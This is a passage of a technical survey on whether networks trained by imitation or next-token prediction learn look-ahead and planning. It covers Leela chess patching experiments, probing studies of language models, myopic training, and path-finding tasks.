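# Evidence of learned look-ahead and planning in networks trained by imitation or prediction

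## How networks learn from a demonstrator, and how researchers look inside them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers give the network examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs come close to those examples. This is called imitation training when the examples record what somebody did, such as the moves of a chess player or the words of a writer. The person or program that produced the examples is called the demonstrator.

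A network trained by imitation or prediction learns to give a high probability to the move a player chose in a chess position, or to the next word in a text. Nobody programs it to plan, but players often choose a move for what it makes possible two or three moves later, and writers choose words with the end of the sentence in mind. The network might reproduce these choices by recognising patterns in the present position. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, give the example of the knight fork, an attack on two pieces at once, which a network could learn to play from its geometry alone. The network might instead work out later moves internally and use them to choose the present one, and several research groups have reported signs of this.

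A network that plans may simply reproduce the plans of a player who wanted to win, and have no aim beyond that. Alternatively, training might leave the network with its own criterion for choosing among options (a learned objective), which could differ from the demonstrator's goal. The two cases look alike from outside as long as the network's moves match the demonstrator's. Telling them apart requires knowing how the network learned and what happens inside it.

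### Layers, heads and the forward pass

Most of these networks are transformers, which split their input into units called tokens. In a language model, a token is a word or a piece of a word; in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, it is one of the 64 squares of the board. For each token, the network keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. In the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied, each square's list has 768 numbers.

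Each layer has a set of attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network, which processes each token's list separately. A head computes a weight for every pair of tokens, and each token receives information from the others in proportion to those weights. On a chessboard that makes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights per head. Leela has 15 layers with 24 heads each, so it computes about 1.5 million attention weights for a single position.

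After the last layer, the network produces a raw score, or logit, for every possible move. Leela computes each move's logit from the final lists of only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A network that gives a probability for each legal move in a position is called a policy network.

A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output, through a fixed number of layers. A conventional chess program can search longer on a harder position, but Leela's policy network uses the same 15 layers for every position, so any look-ahead it performs must happen within those layers. Language models also have a fixed depth, but they run a new pass for each token they write, and each pass can use what earlier passes computed.

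### Measuring resemblance to the demonstrator

Training requires a number for how far the network is from the demonstrator. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln p(a)$$

Here π(a) is the share that the demonstrator gives to move a, and p(a) is the probability that the network gives to it. Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C. The demonstrator's shares are 70, 25 and 5 per cent, and the network currently gives 50, 30 and 20 per cent. The loss is

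$$-(0.70\ln 0.50 + 0.25\ln 0.30 + 0.05\ln 0.20) \approx 0.87$$

The loss cannot fall below 0.75, the value it reaches when the network's probabilities equal the demonstrator's. Training pushes each logit in proportion to π(a) − p(a), so here it raises A's logit (+0.20), lowers B's slightly (−0.05) and lowers C's more (−0.15).

Suppose a second network gives A 98 per cent and the other two moves 1 per cent each. Like the first network, it gives the demonstrator's favourite move the highest probability, but its loss is much worse, at 1.40. Cross-entropy measures how closely the network's probabilities for all the moves match the demonstrator's, and it has no term for winning the game. Training on this loss can produce planning only to the extent that working out later moves helps to predict the present one.

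A human demonstrator usually provides one recorded move per position. The share of that move is then 1, and the formula simplifies to −ln p of the move played. For the first network above, this is 0.69 if the person played A and 1.61 if the person played C. Next-word prediction works the same way. The writer of the text is the demonstrator, and the options are all the tokens in the model's vocabulary.

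### Leela learned from a search

Leela is modeled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero combines a network with a Monte Carlo tree search. The network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. The search uses both to explore possible continuations before the program chooses a move.

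For every move the search keeps three numbers: the network's initial probability P, the number of visits N so far, and the average result Q of those visits, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. It starts at the current position and follows, at each step, the move with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\text{total visits}}}{1+N(a)}$$

until it arrives at a position that the network has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position once. The search then passes the result back along the path and flips its sign at every move, because what is good for one side is bad for the other. This is the form of the rule that Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, give for Leela, where the factor c grows slowly with the number of visits.

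In the example of moves A, B and C, let the network's 50, 30 and 20 per cent be P, and let c be 2. After 25 visits, A has had 16, B 6 and C 3, and their average results are 0.10, 0.05 and −0.20. The formula gives 0.39, 0.48 and 0.30. A has the best average, but B gets the next visit because the search has examined it less than A. After some hundreds of rounds, the visits concentrate on the moves whose results stay good under further search, and each move's share of the visits becomes the training target. The 70, 25 and 5 per cent of the earlier example could be 560, 200 and 40 visits out of 800. That total is realistic. When Sandmann and colleagues reran the search with the original training settings on two sets of chess puzzles, it stopped after a median of 809 visits on one set and 861 on the other.

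AlphaZero's full loss has three terms:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\ln p(a) + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises the gap between the predicted result v and the actual result z, the middle term is the cross-entropy between visit shares and move probabilities, and the last term keeps the weights θ small. AlphaZero repeatedly uses a single network to guide the search and trains that same network on the search's output. According to Jenner and colleagues, the developers of the Leela network used in the look-ahead experiments instead trained it by supervised learning on search records that an earlier network had produced.

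Leela's demonstrator is an earlier network that runs hundreds of rounds of search for each move, which makes it slower but far stronger than a network on its own. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, rated a Leela network at 2292 on the Elo scale of playing strength when it chose moves with its policy alone, and at 2858 when it had 400 rounds of search. With that gap, the stronger side should take about 96 per cent of the points. The network behind the search seems to matter less than the search. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained networks on games from two quite different kinds of Leela network and got virtually identical playing strengths.

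Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, point to two mismatches in training a network to copy a search when it will play without one. First, visit shares are only a noisy guide to the move that would win most often for a player who cannot search. Second, the training positions come from games played with search, but the network on its own chooses different moves and ends up in different kinds of positions.

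Paul Christiano has proposed the same step as a way to supervise AI on tasks too hard for a person to judge. In his method, iterated amplification, a person answers a question with help from several copies of a model, and the model then learns to predict the team's answers. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested the method on small algorithmic problems. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) treats AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, as a proof of concept for this loop of amplifying and distilling. Leela is also a working instance of the loop.

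The comparison gives a reason to doubt that Leela contains a copy of the search. The student in such a loop sees the results of the slower process but none of its steps, and Christiano and colleagues expect that what it learns will generally not mirror the procedure that generated its training data. A network can learn to predict the results of a search without searching, so experiments are needed to determine whether Leela searches.

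### Other networks, other demonstrators

The networks that figure in the debate over learned planning differ a good deal in how they learned.

| Network | Training signal | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Leela's policy network | Visit shares from search records; also the result of the game | An earlier network plus Monte Carlo tree search |
| Searchless chess transformer of Ruoss and colleagues | Estimated winning chances after each legal move | The engine Stockfish 16, as a judge of moves |
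| Maia-3 | The move a person played; also the result of the game | Human players on the website Lichess |
| Qwen-3, Gemma-3, Llama-3 | Text prediction, then further training | Authors of text, at the first stage |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Text prediction, then further training | Authors of text, at the first stage |
| Sokoban agents | Reward for solving the puzzle | None |

Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million human games and had Stockfish, a leading conventional chess engine, spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move in every position, which gave 15.3 billion estimates. Their largest network, with 270 million weights, learned to predict which of 128 bands each estimate falls into. To play, it evaluates each legal move in a separate forward pass, and the program picks the move with the highest expected value. The network therefore imitates Stockfish's evaluations,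 although the team also trained a variant to predict Stockfish's preferred move, using the −ln p loss. Memory cannot explain the largest network's strength, because it solved 95.4 per cent of the test puzzles and only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions occur in the training data.

Maia-3 comes closest to pure imitation of people. Monroe and colleagues trained it on fast games from Lichess to predict the move a person made, including mistakes, and the largest version predicts 57.1 per cent of moves correctly. The network also receives both players' ratings, each as a blend of a "weak" and a "strong" vector. A rating of 1500, for example, is 70 per cent weak and 30 per cent strong. The same set of weights can therefore imitate a beginner or a master, depending on the rating it is given.

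Developers first trained the language models in the table to predict text, then trained them further, typically on examples of good answers and on scores for the models' own answers. The Sokoban agents learned a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. They learned it by trial and error from reward alone, so studying them can test whether planning arises in a network, but not whether imitation produces it.

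Few of these networks were trained only to imitate, so finding planning in one of them does not by itself show that imitation produced it. Leela and Maia-3 learned to predict the winner as well as the demonstrator's move, using the same layers for both. Learning to predict the winner could lead a network to represent later consequences even without imitation. Maia-3's training gives this prediction a tenth of the weight of the move prediction, which reduces the concern but does not remove it. In a language model, a planning mechanism might have developed during text prediction or during later training, and only comparing the model before and after the later training could show which.

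### Probes, patching, ablation and steering

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read some fact from the activations of an already trained network. Activations are the numbers the network computes during a forward pass. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, describes an early use in chess. Thomas McGrath and colleagues (2022) trained simple probes on AlphaZero at various depths and stages of its training, and found that the "bishop pair" (having both bishops) showed up most clearly in the middle to late layers, late in training.

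A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network's activations, but not that the network uses it, since activations can contain plenty that has no effect on the output. The probe itself may also compute the fact from simpler information that any network would pass along. The standard check for this is to train the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights. Jenner and colleagues did this with their probe for a later move in chess, which was right 92 per cent of the time on the trained network and 15 per cent on the random copy.

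To find out what the output depends on, researchers have to interfere with the forward pass. In *activation patching* they run the network on two inputs that differ in some detail, copy selected activations from the second run into the first, and let the first run continue. In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White wins by putting a knight on g6, and the altered version of the position differs at h6. They replaced the activations of one square in one layer at a time and measured how far the log odds of the winning move fell. (The log odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the move's probability, so a fall of 1.5 takes a move from 50 per cent to 18.) In early layers, patching h6, where the positions differ, had the largest effect. In the last layers, the largest effect came from patching g6, where the knight lands and whose activations the network uses to output the move. Both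 results are as expected, which suggests that the method works.

Patching gives causal evidence, but only about the differences between the two inputs. If the altered position differs in many ways, any of them could explain a drop in the log odds. Jenner and colleagues therefore generated many small alterations and kept those that changed Leela's preferred move while hardly affecting a weaker network, so that shallow features would mostly cancel out. Even then, a patch can show that the activations on a square matter, but not what they represent.

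*Ablation* is a cruder method in which researchers set an activation or an attention weight to zero and measure what changes. Litman silenced each of the 128 attention heads of a Maia-3 network in turn, on hundreds of positions with a knight fork, and recorded the change in the logit of the forking move. He repeated this at every rating from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100. The heads that mattered were deeper in the network at higher ratings, on average 0.88 of a layer deeper at 2500 than at 700. The weights were the same throughout, so a mechanism that researchers locate at one setting may be elsewhere in the network at another.

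A large effect from ablation may mean that the network relied on the missing part in that position, or that the later layers failed because they never received a zero from that part in training. To guard against the second possibility, researchers ablate comparable parts elsewhere and check that this has little effect. A small effect is also ambiguous, because other heads may supply the same information.

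*Steering* pushes activations in a chosen direction instead of removing them. Sandmann and colleagues computed the direction in which small changes make Leela favour moves that reduce the opponent's threats. They scored the threats with a hand-written formula from an old version of Stockfish. Then they pushed the activations the opposite way at a late layer, so that the network put less emphasis on these threats. It solved 92.4 per cent of puzzles, up from 88.6 per cent. Fifty random directions tested the same way had much less effect, so it is unlikely that just any disturbance would have produced this gain.

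The label on a direction may be wrong, however. Moves that ignore the opponent's threats are often captures, checks or sacrifices, and the push might work by favouring those types of move, whatever their risk. Sandmann and colleagues tested this across 31 concepts. Concepts that separated move types more sharply did steer somewhat better (a rank correlation of 0.37), but the threat concept steered better than that relationship predicts, so its label is probably at least partly right. Even a correct label would show only that the direction can change what the network plays, not that the network aims to avoid threats, because a habit learned from the search records would respond to the same push.

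## Information about the future: what probes find and what training rewards

The weakest property related to planning is information about the future. A network has it if researchers can read a later output from its present activations. Look-ahead is a stronger property because it requires the network to represent a specific later step and use that representation to choose the present one. A probe alone can establish only that a network has information about the future.

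### Reading later words from one token

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) looked for such information in GPT-J-6B, an open language model with 28 layers. They tried to predict what the model would write up to four tokens later from the 4,096 numbers it holds for a single token at a single layer. For example, the next token after "Madison Square Garden is located in" is "New", and the question is whether the activations at "in" already contain "York".

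Their simplest tool was a linear probe. A more powerful method was to transplant the state from "in" into another run of the same model, at the end of an unrelated prompt, and let the model continue. The best prompt consisted of ten artificial tokens, which they trained to make the model produce the later words. On 1,000 test tokens, this method recovered the token after next more than 48 per cent of the time, compared with 20.1 per cent for a bigram model, which guesses each token from the one before it.

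The 48 per cent figure is generous because Pal and colleagues tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. The transplant method also supplies the next token, and a model given "New" can predict "York" with little information from the transplant. The linear probes, which used only the activations, were right about a quarter of the time at the layer where the transplant worked best. The transplant's accuracy also depended heavily on GPT-J's confidence in its next token. It recovered the token after next in 95 per cent of cases when that confidence was above 90 per cent, and in 26 per cent of cases when it was below 30 per cent.

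### Reading properties of a whole response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, looked much further ahead. They recorded a model's activations on a prompt, before it had written anything, and trained small neural networks to predict six properties of the coming response:

- its length in tokens
- the number of steps in a mathematical solution
- which animal would appear in a story
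- which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether its verdict on a factual statement would match the truth

The researchers picked properties that the first word of the response does not reveal. The main tests covered four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights, each in a base version and a version trained further to follow instructions.

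The probes beat random guessing on every property. For length and number of steps, their predictions correlated strongly with the real values in the instruction-following models and more weakly in the base models. A probe trained on one set of prompts also worked on another set for the same task, though less accurately. When Dong and colleagues prompted the models to estimate the length of their own answers, the base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the real lengths, and the instruction-following models' estimates were far worse than the probes' predictions.

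Hanna and Ameisen (2026) repeated the animal experiment in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. Their probe had an F1 score between 0.6 and 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1, for Llama-3-8B, one of the models in the original study. Random guessing among the four animals would score about 0.25.

### Why this is not yet planning

Dong and colleagues count a successful probe as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen disagree, giving the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict the model's output many tokens ahead, but producing the sequence takes no planning, since each number follows from the one before.

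Something similar could explain the results on whole responses. A story that opens on a farm is more likely to include a cow than a shark, and a broad question tends to get a long answer. A probe could therefore beat random guessing by detecting the farm or the breadth of the question in the activations, even if the model chose the animal only when it reached that word.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the information the animal probe found affects the story. They paired prompts that led to different animals, patched the last token's activations in every layer from one prompt into the other, and let the model write. If those activations determined the animal, the other prompt's animal should have appeared. It appeared in fewer than 10 per cent of cases in every model they tested, and in most cases the animal did not change. But the earlier tokens kept their original activations, which the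 model could still use. The result is therefore evidence against the model storing its choice of animal at the last token, but the choice could still be spread across the prompt. The stories also showed little sign that the models had prepared for a particular animal. One model wrote of "a small, curious fox", but those adjectives would suit many other animals.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, measured how far ahead linear probes can predict specific words in ordinary text. They had three models continue 1,200 passages from the Pile, a large collection of text, and trained probes at every layer to predict the token a given number of steps ahead. A prediction counted as correct if the right token was among the probe's top five. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens it was no better than guessing the most frequent words, at any layer of any model. The same kind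 of probe did far better at a similar distance when the models were completing rhyming couplets, where the last word has to fit a known sound.

These findings are compatible with those of Dong and colleagues, because a model's activations can indicate that its answer will be long and about oceans without determining the eighth word. Linear probes may also miss information that the activations hold in a more complicated form, as the gap between the two methods in *Future Lens* suggests. Still, none of this evidence indicates that language models routinely settle on particular words far in advance.

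### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

A network trained to predict the next token can also carry information about later ones. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) compares two explanations. Under *pre-caching*, the network computes something now that does not help with the next token but will help later. Under *breadcrumbs*, it computes only what helps with the next token, and the same information happens to be useful later.

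Ordinary training can produce either. The loss on a text is the sum of the losses at its positions, L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ. Later positions can attend to the activations at earlier ones, so the loss at position j depends on what the network computed at every position i up to j. Training adjusts the weights θ according to

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j \ge i} \frac{\partial L_j}{\partial \theta_i}$$

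where θᵢ stands for the weights as the network uses them at position i. The terms with j = i favour computations that help immediately, and the terms with j > i favour computations that help later. Wu and colleagues remove the terms with j > i, and call the result *myopic training*. A myopic network can still attend to earlier positions, but training never changes what it computes at one position for the benefit of another. The difference in loss between a myopic network and an ordinary one, the *myopia gap*, therefore measures how much pre-caching is worth.

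They first built a task that demands pre-caching. At each position n the network receives a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. It has to output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

With the switch off, the answer at position n is xₙ. With the switch on, it is the sum of the sines for the ten preceding numbers. The sine for xₙ can therefore help only at the ten positions after n. A two-layer network would struggle to compute ten sines at once, but it can compute one at each position and add them up when the switch is on.

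Ordinary training led to this solution. A linear probe could read the sine for xₙ at position n after the first layer, and the probe could not have computed it from xₙ, because the two are almost uncorrelated. With p at 0.3, the ordinary network's error was 0.003 and the myopic network's was 1.03. A network that always outputs zero would have an error of 1.26. Pre-caching emerged even with p at 0.01, where about 90 per cent of the sines are never needed (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). The ordinary network's error was then 0.096 and the myopic network's was 1.10.

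In natural language the gap was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the design of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on 4.6 million short passages. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a network that could not use earlier positions at all. Using earlier positions therefore lowered the loss by 2.05, and the myopic network achieved 1.93 of that reduction, or 94 per cent. At this size, breadcrumbs account for nearly all of the benefit of earlier positions.

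Pre-caching seems to matter more in larger models. Wu and colleagues also trained models from the Pythia family, with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, and the gap widened with size from 70 million upwards. These models had already had ordinary training, so part of the gap may come from unlearning old habits. All of them are small by current standards.

Pre-caching means computing something now for use in a later output, while look-ahead means that a later step influences the present output. A network could pre-cache without looking ahead if it stored useful results for later but never chose a word because of what comes after it. Look-ahead can also occur without pre-caching. Leela's policy network chooses each move in a single forward pass, so any look-ahead there must help predict the present move.

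### A task where training hides the need to plan

Training does not always teach a network to look ahead, even when doing so would lower the loss on the current step. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) demonstrate this in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* with a path-finding task on a star-shaped graph, in which several arms lead out from a centre.

Suppose the centre is node 7 and there are three arms: 7→12→40→3, 7→25→61→88 and 7→54→19→30. The prompt lists the nine connections in random order, then gives the start (7) and the goal (88). The correct answer is 7, 25, 61, 88. A solver that starts from the centre has to follow each arm to see where it ends. Working back from the goal is easier because only one connection leads into each node, so 88 leads back to 61, then 25, then 7.

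Language models usually learn by *teacher forcing*. When the network predicts a token, its input contains the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have written different ones. To predict 61, the network only has to find the connection that starts at 25, the last number in the answer it has been given so far. It can predict 88 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

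The cheat fails only at the first step out of the centre, where three connections are available. A network that guesses there and follows the connections afterwards has a total loss of ln 3 ≈ 1.10 over the path, compared with zero for a network that finds the right arm. Looking ahead therefore lowers the loss, but only on that one token.

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this makes the solution very hard to learn. Once the network uses the cheat to predict the later nodes, it stops learning from them, although they could have taught it to trace the path back one step at a time. Only the first node is left to learn from, and a single wrong operation in the chain leads to the wrong node, so a partly correct chain is scored as wrong. If each of five operations had ten candidates, there would be 10⁵ = 100,000 combinations to try, with no sign of which wrong ones were closer.

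Bachmann and Nagarajan trained networks on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. They used a small transformer trained from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 model and Mamba, which is not a transformer. On graphs with d arms, the networks found the right path about one time in d, as random guessing would. When given a random first node, the networks almost always followed its arm to the end, whether or not it led to the goal, so they had learned the cheat.

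Two changes to the training support this diagnosis. When the answers listed the path backwards from the goal, even networks trained from scratch learned the task. In a harder variant, Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the earlier answer tokens in the input with identical dummy tokens, so the network had to work out the whole path from the prompt. On most graphs it could not fit even the training examples, but on some of the easier ones it succeeded, learning the nodes nearest the goal first. A transformer can therefore hold an entire path internally before it outputs the first node, although ordinary training on the same graphs did not produce this ability.

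*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) describes the path-star task as a counterexample to the idea that next-token prediction can teach anything. How far this applies to ordinary text is uncertain. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that a model trained on stories would learn to explain plot twists after they happen, not to set them up, but they did not test this, and their experiments did not include very large models. Hanna and Ameisen say that later reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs may create more pressure to plan, because the model has to continue from any poor word it picks. Under teacher forcing, it receives the right word before it continues.

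### Learning to search a graph

Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, removed the cheat by asking for only one step. Their networks received a start, a goal and a list of one-way connections that formed no loops, and had to output the next node on a path from the start to the goal. A graph's difficulty was roughly the number of steps the network had to look ahead to tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

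The networks learned different things depending on the mix of graphs in their training data. Each was a small six-layer transformer trained on 883 million examples, with graphs of up to 41 nodes. Randomly generated graphs usually require only one or two steps of look-ahead, and the network trained on them did badly on graphs that required five. Saparov and colleagues also generated graphs in which every look-ahead distance was equally common and simple shortcuts did not help. A network trained on these was almost perfect at every distance. Another, trained only on distances up to 12, could also handle 13 and 14 but nothing longer.

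They also trained a network on star graphs, and it did reasonably well on the balanced set too. So a network can learn the first step out of the centre from that step alone, at least under favourable conditions. This network saw over 4,000 times as many examples as Bachmann and Nagarajan's networks did, and each of its tokens could attend to all the others instead of only the earlier ones.

Saparov and colleagues altered attention weights and patched activations to work out how the trained networks solve the task. The activations for each node record which other nodes are reachable from it, and each layer merges these records. If one layer encodes that node 3 is reachable from node 1 and node 5 from node 3, the next layer can add that node 5 is reachable from node 1. The network does this for all nodes at once, and the distance covered can double with each layer.

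Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied the related task of deciding whether two nodes are connected. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can handle graphs up to 3ᴸ steps across, which is 9 steps for two layers and 27 for three. A fixed number of layers therefore restricts look-ahead less than it might seem. But the prompts in this task contain the whole graph, while a chess network must compute the later positions.

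The networks that Saparov and colleagues trained struggled more as the graphs grew, and adding parameters did not help. Letting the networks write out intermediate steps made the task easier, but they still struggled on larger graphs. The researchers conclude that transformers will not learn to search robustly through scale alone. Their evidence comes from small networks trained only on this task, so it does not settle what large models can learn from varied text or from reinforcement learning.

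Ye and colleagues trace failures of this kind to the training data. They proved that training graphs within the network's range push it towards the exact method, while graphs beyond its range push it towards a crude rule based on how many connections each node has. When they kept the training graphs within range, standard transformers also learned the exact method. Success also depends on the type of graph. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy on grids but poor generalisation on graphs made of disconnected chains. If examples beyond a network's range have the same effect in imitation more broadly, a demonstrator whose plans are too deep for the network may teach it to use superficial cues instead of look-ahead.

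### Training look-ahead directly

Developers can also put look-ahead into the training objective. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, do this with a method they call latent lookahead. At chosen points in a text, the network does not output a token straight away. It feeds its final activations back into its own input for a fixed number of steps, τ, which produces a row of τ internal tokens. Training pushes the first of these to predict the next real token, the second to predict the one after that, and so on:

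$$L_{\text{latent}} = -\sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{\tau} \ln p(x_{i+j})$$

The outer sum runs over the chosen points, and training adds this term to the usual next-token loss. The internal tokens can all attend to one another, so a prediction about a later token can change the prediction of the next one before the network outputs a token.

A Sudoku example from Noci and colleagues shows why this could help. The first blank cell could hold 1 or 3, but a later blank can only hold 3, so the first must be 1. A network that fills the cells in order has to take the later cell into account before it writes the first number.

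The extra steps also give the network more computation, which might help on its own. To check this, Noci and colleagues trained a comparison network that received extra "pause" tokens but no training to predict further ahead. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two sizes of Sudoku, a set of logic questions called ProsQA, and mazes.

| Training | 4×4 Sudoku | 9×9 Sudoku | ProsQA | Maze |
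|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 78.0 | 12.5 | 80.5 | 18.5 |
| With pause tokens | 86.0 | 12.5 | 82.5 | 19.5 |
| With latent lookahead | 93.5 | 35.5 | 91.8 | 21.5 |

Pause tokens alone account for about half of the improvement on the small Sudoku but make no difference on the full-sized one, where latent lookahead nearly triples the score. The method improves results on mazes only slightly, so it does not make the network a good planner in general. The network is also still trained by imitation, because the targets of the added term are the demonstrator's own later steps.

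## Look-ahead in a chess network: later moves that change the present one

Probes alone cannot establish look-ahead, so Jenner and colleagues also altered what Leela's policy network stores about later moves and measured the effect on its choice of current move. Their experiments gave the first causal evidence of look-ahead in a network that nobody had built to demonstrate it. Leela's developers built it to win at chess, whereas Saparov and colleagues trained their graph-searching transformers on a single task designed for research.

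The network has 109 million weights, a little fewer than the GPT-2 model in the myopic-training experiment. The team switched off the tree search and studied single forward passes. A slightly smaller Leela network playing without search on Lichess reached ratings above 2600, below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

One puzzle shows what the experiments were looking for. A white knight on f4 blocks a white rook on d4 from reaching h4. White moves the knight to g6, giving check. The black king cannot escape to g8 because the white queen covers it, so Black has to take the knight with the h7 pawn. That capture opens the h-file in front of the king. The knight no longer blocks the rook, which moves to h4 and gives checkmate.

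The knight move is the first move of this line, the pawn capture is the second, and the rook move is the third. After two moves White has simply lost a knight, and only the third move justifies the sacrifice. If Leela looks ahead, its activations should represent the rook's arrival on h4, and its preference for the knight move should depend on that representation.

### Selecting the puzzles

Strong players choose many of their moves without calculating, and Leela may do the same. Jenner and colleagues therefore looked for positions that are hard to judge at a glance. They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with one winning move and a recorded principal variation (the best line for both sides) of at least three moves. To filter them they used a second network from the Leela family, Little Demon 2, which has only 390,000 weights. A puzzle stayed in the set if it met three conditions:

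- The weaker network gave no more than 10 per cent to any of the player's own moves in the line.
- Leela gave at least 50 per cent to every one of those moves.
- The weaker network gave at least 50 per cent to the opponent's reply.

About 22,500 puzzles passed, or 2.5 per cent of the original set.

The first condition removes puzzles that a small network can solve, presumably with simple patterns. In easy puzzles, Leela could find the right move without looking ahead, so disturbing its representation of the third move might change nothing. Because of the second condition, the researchers know which line to look for. When Leela gets a puzzle wrong, it may be looking ahead along any of many bad lines. The third condition makes the reply predictable. If Black had two good answers to the knight move, White's next move would depend on which one Black chose, and there would be no single third move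 to find.

The team set these thresholds after looking at a few puzzles and did not adjust them to improve the later results. The selection therefore favours difficult positions, but not ones where the experiments happened to work. It also favours sacrifices. In 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original set, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, as it does when the pawn captures on g6.

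### Selecting the changes to the board

For activation patching, Jenner and colleagues needed an altered version of each position in which a small difference on the board changes the best move.

A program generated the candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving some other piece to an empty square. This usually gave a few hundred legal positions per puzzle. In the example, the altered version has a pawn on h6, between h4 and the black king. The rook would no longer give check from h4, so the sacrifice would lose a knight for nothing.

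The program then kept a change only if Leela's probability for the original winning move fell below 10 per cent and the weaker network's log odds for that move fell by no more than 0.2, which is about the difference between 10 and 8.3 per cent. The second condition removed changes with an obvious effect, such as an enemy pawn attacking the square where the piece lands. The program also rejected changes that made the player's position clearly better, because a new opportunity, such as a queen left open to capture, would lower Leela's probability for the original move without making that move bad. It chose the remaining candidate that changed the weaker network's probabilities least.

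Because shallow features mostly cancel out, the remaining differences in Leela's activations should largely reflect whatever lets it solve a puzzle that the weaker network fails. That could be look-ahead or a complicated pattern that only a large network can represent.

The selection guarantees that some of the activations matter, because replacing all of them at once would make Leela behave as it does in the altered position, where it gives the winning move a probability of less than 10 per cent. The experiment measures which squares carry the effect, which the selection does not determine.

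The team also trained Leela a little further so that it could work from the current position alone. The network normally receives the last eight board positions, so altering a position would have required inventing a past for it. The modified network solved puzzles and played as well as the original.

### Patching the square where the rook will land

In the example, h6 mattered most in the early layers and g6 in the late ones, as expected. Around layer 10 (the layers are numbered 0 to 14), the most important square was unexpectedly h4. That square is empty in both versions of the position, and neither the knight nor the pawn moves there, but the rook lands there two moves later.

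The pattern held across the data. Patching the landing square of the third move at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average. To see what this means, take a move with a probability of 50 per cent. Its odds are 1 to 1, so its log odds are 0, and after the fall they are −1.88. Converting back gives

$$p = \frac{e^{-1.88}}{1+e^{-1.88}} \approx \frac{0.153}{1.153} \approx 0.13$$

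The move's probability therefore falls from 50 to 13 per cent. The final probability depends on the initial one. Leela assigns the knight move in the example a probability of about 71 per cent, and the same proportional fall in odds would reduce it to 27 per cent.

For comparison, Jenner and colleagues excluded the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves, which usually left 61 squares. They took the largest effect among these in each puzzle and averaged those maxima. The average at layer 10 was 0.55, enough to lower a move's probability from 50 to 37 per cent. This is a demanding comparison because it sets one square, fixed in advance by the puzzle's solution, against whichever of the 61 had the largest effect. The gap would be hard to explain as damage that any disturbance in the middle of the network causes.

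The landing square of the second move had no comparable effect, even in puzzles where the first move lands on a different square. The team suggests that there may be little to store, because the opponent's reply is usually obvious in these puzzles. Another possible reason is that losing track of the reply, such as the pawn capture on g6, would not make the first move look worse. The team does not know why Leela seems to keep this information mainly on the squares where pieces land and not on those they leave.

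However, the activations on h4 may not represent a rook arriving there, because a network that had only learned to recognise this type of mate would also need to examine h4.

### An attention head that links the third move to the first

Leela computes the logit of the knight move from the final activations on f4 and g6. If information about the rook's move is stored on h4, it has to reach one of those squares to affect the logit. Jenner and colleagues looked for how it gets there by patching the output of one attention head at a time. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any of the other 359 heads.

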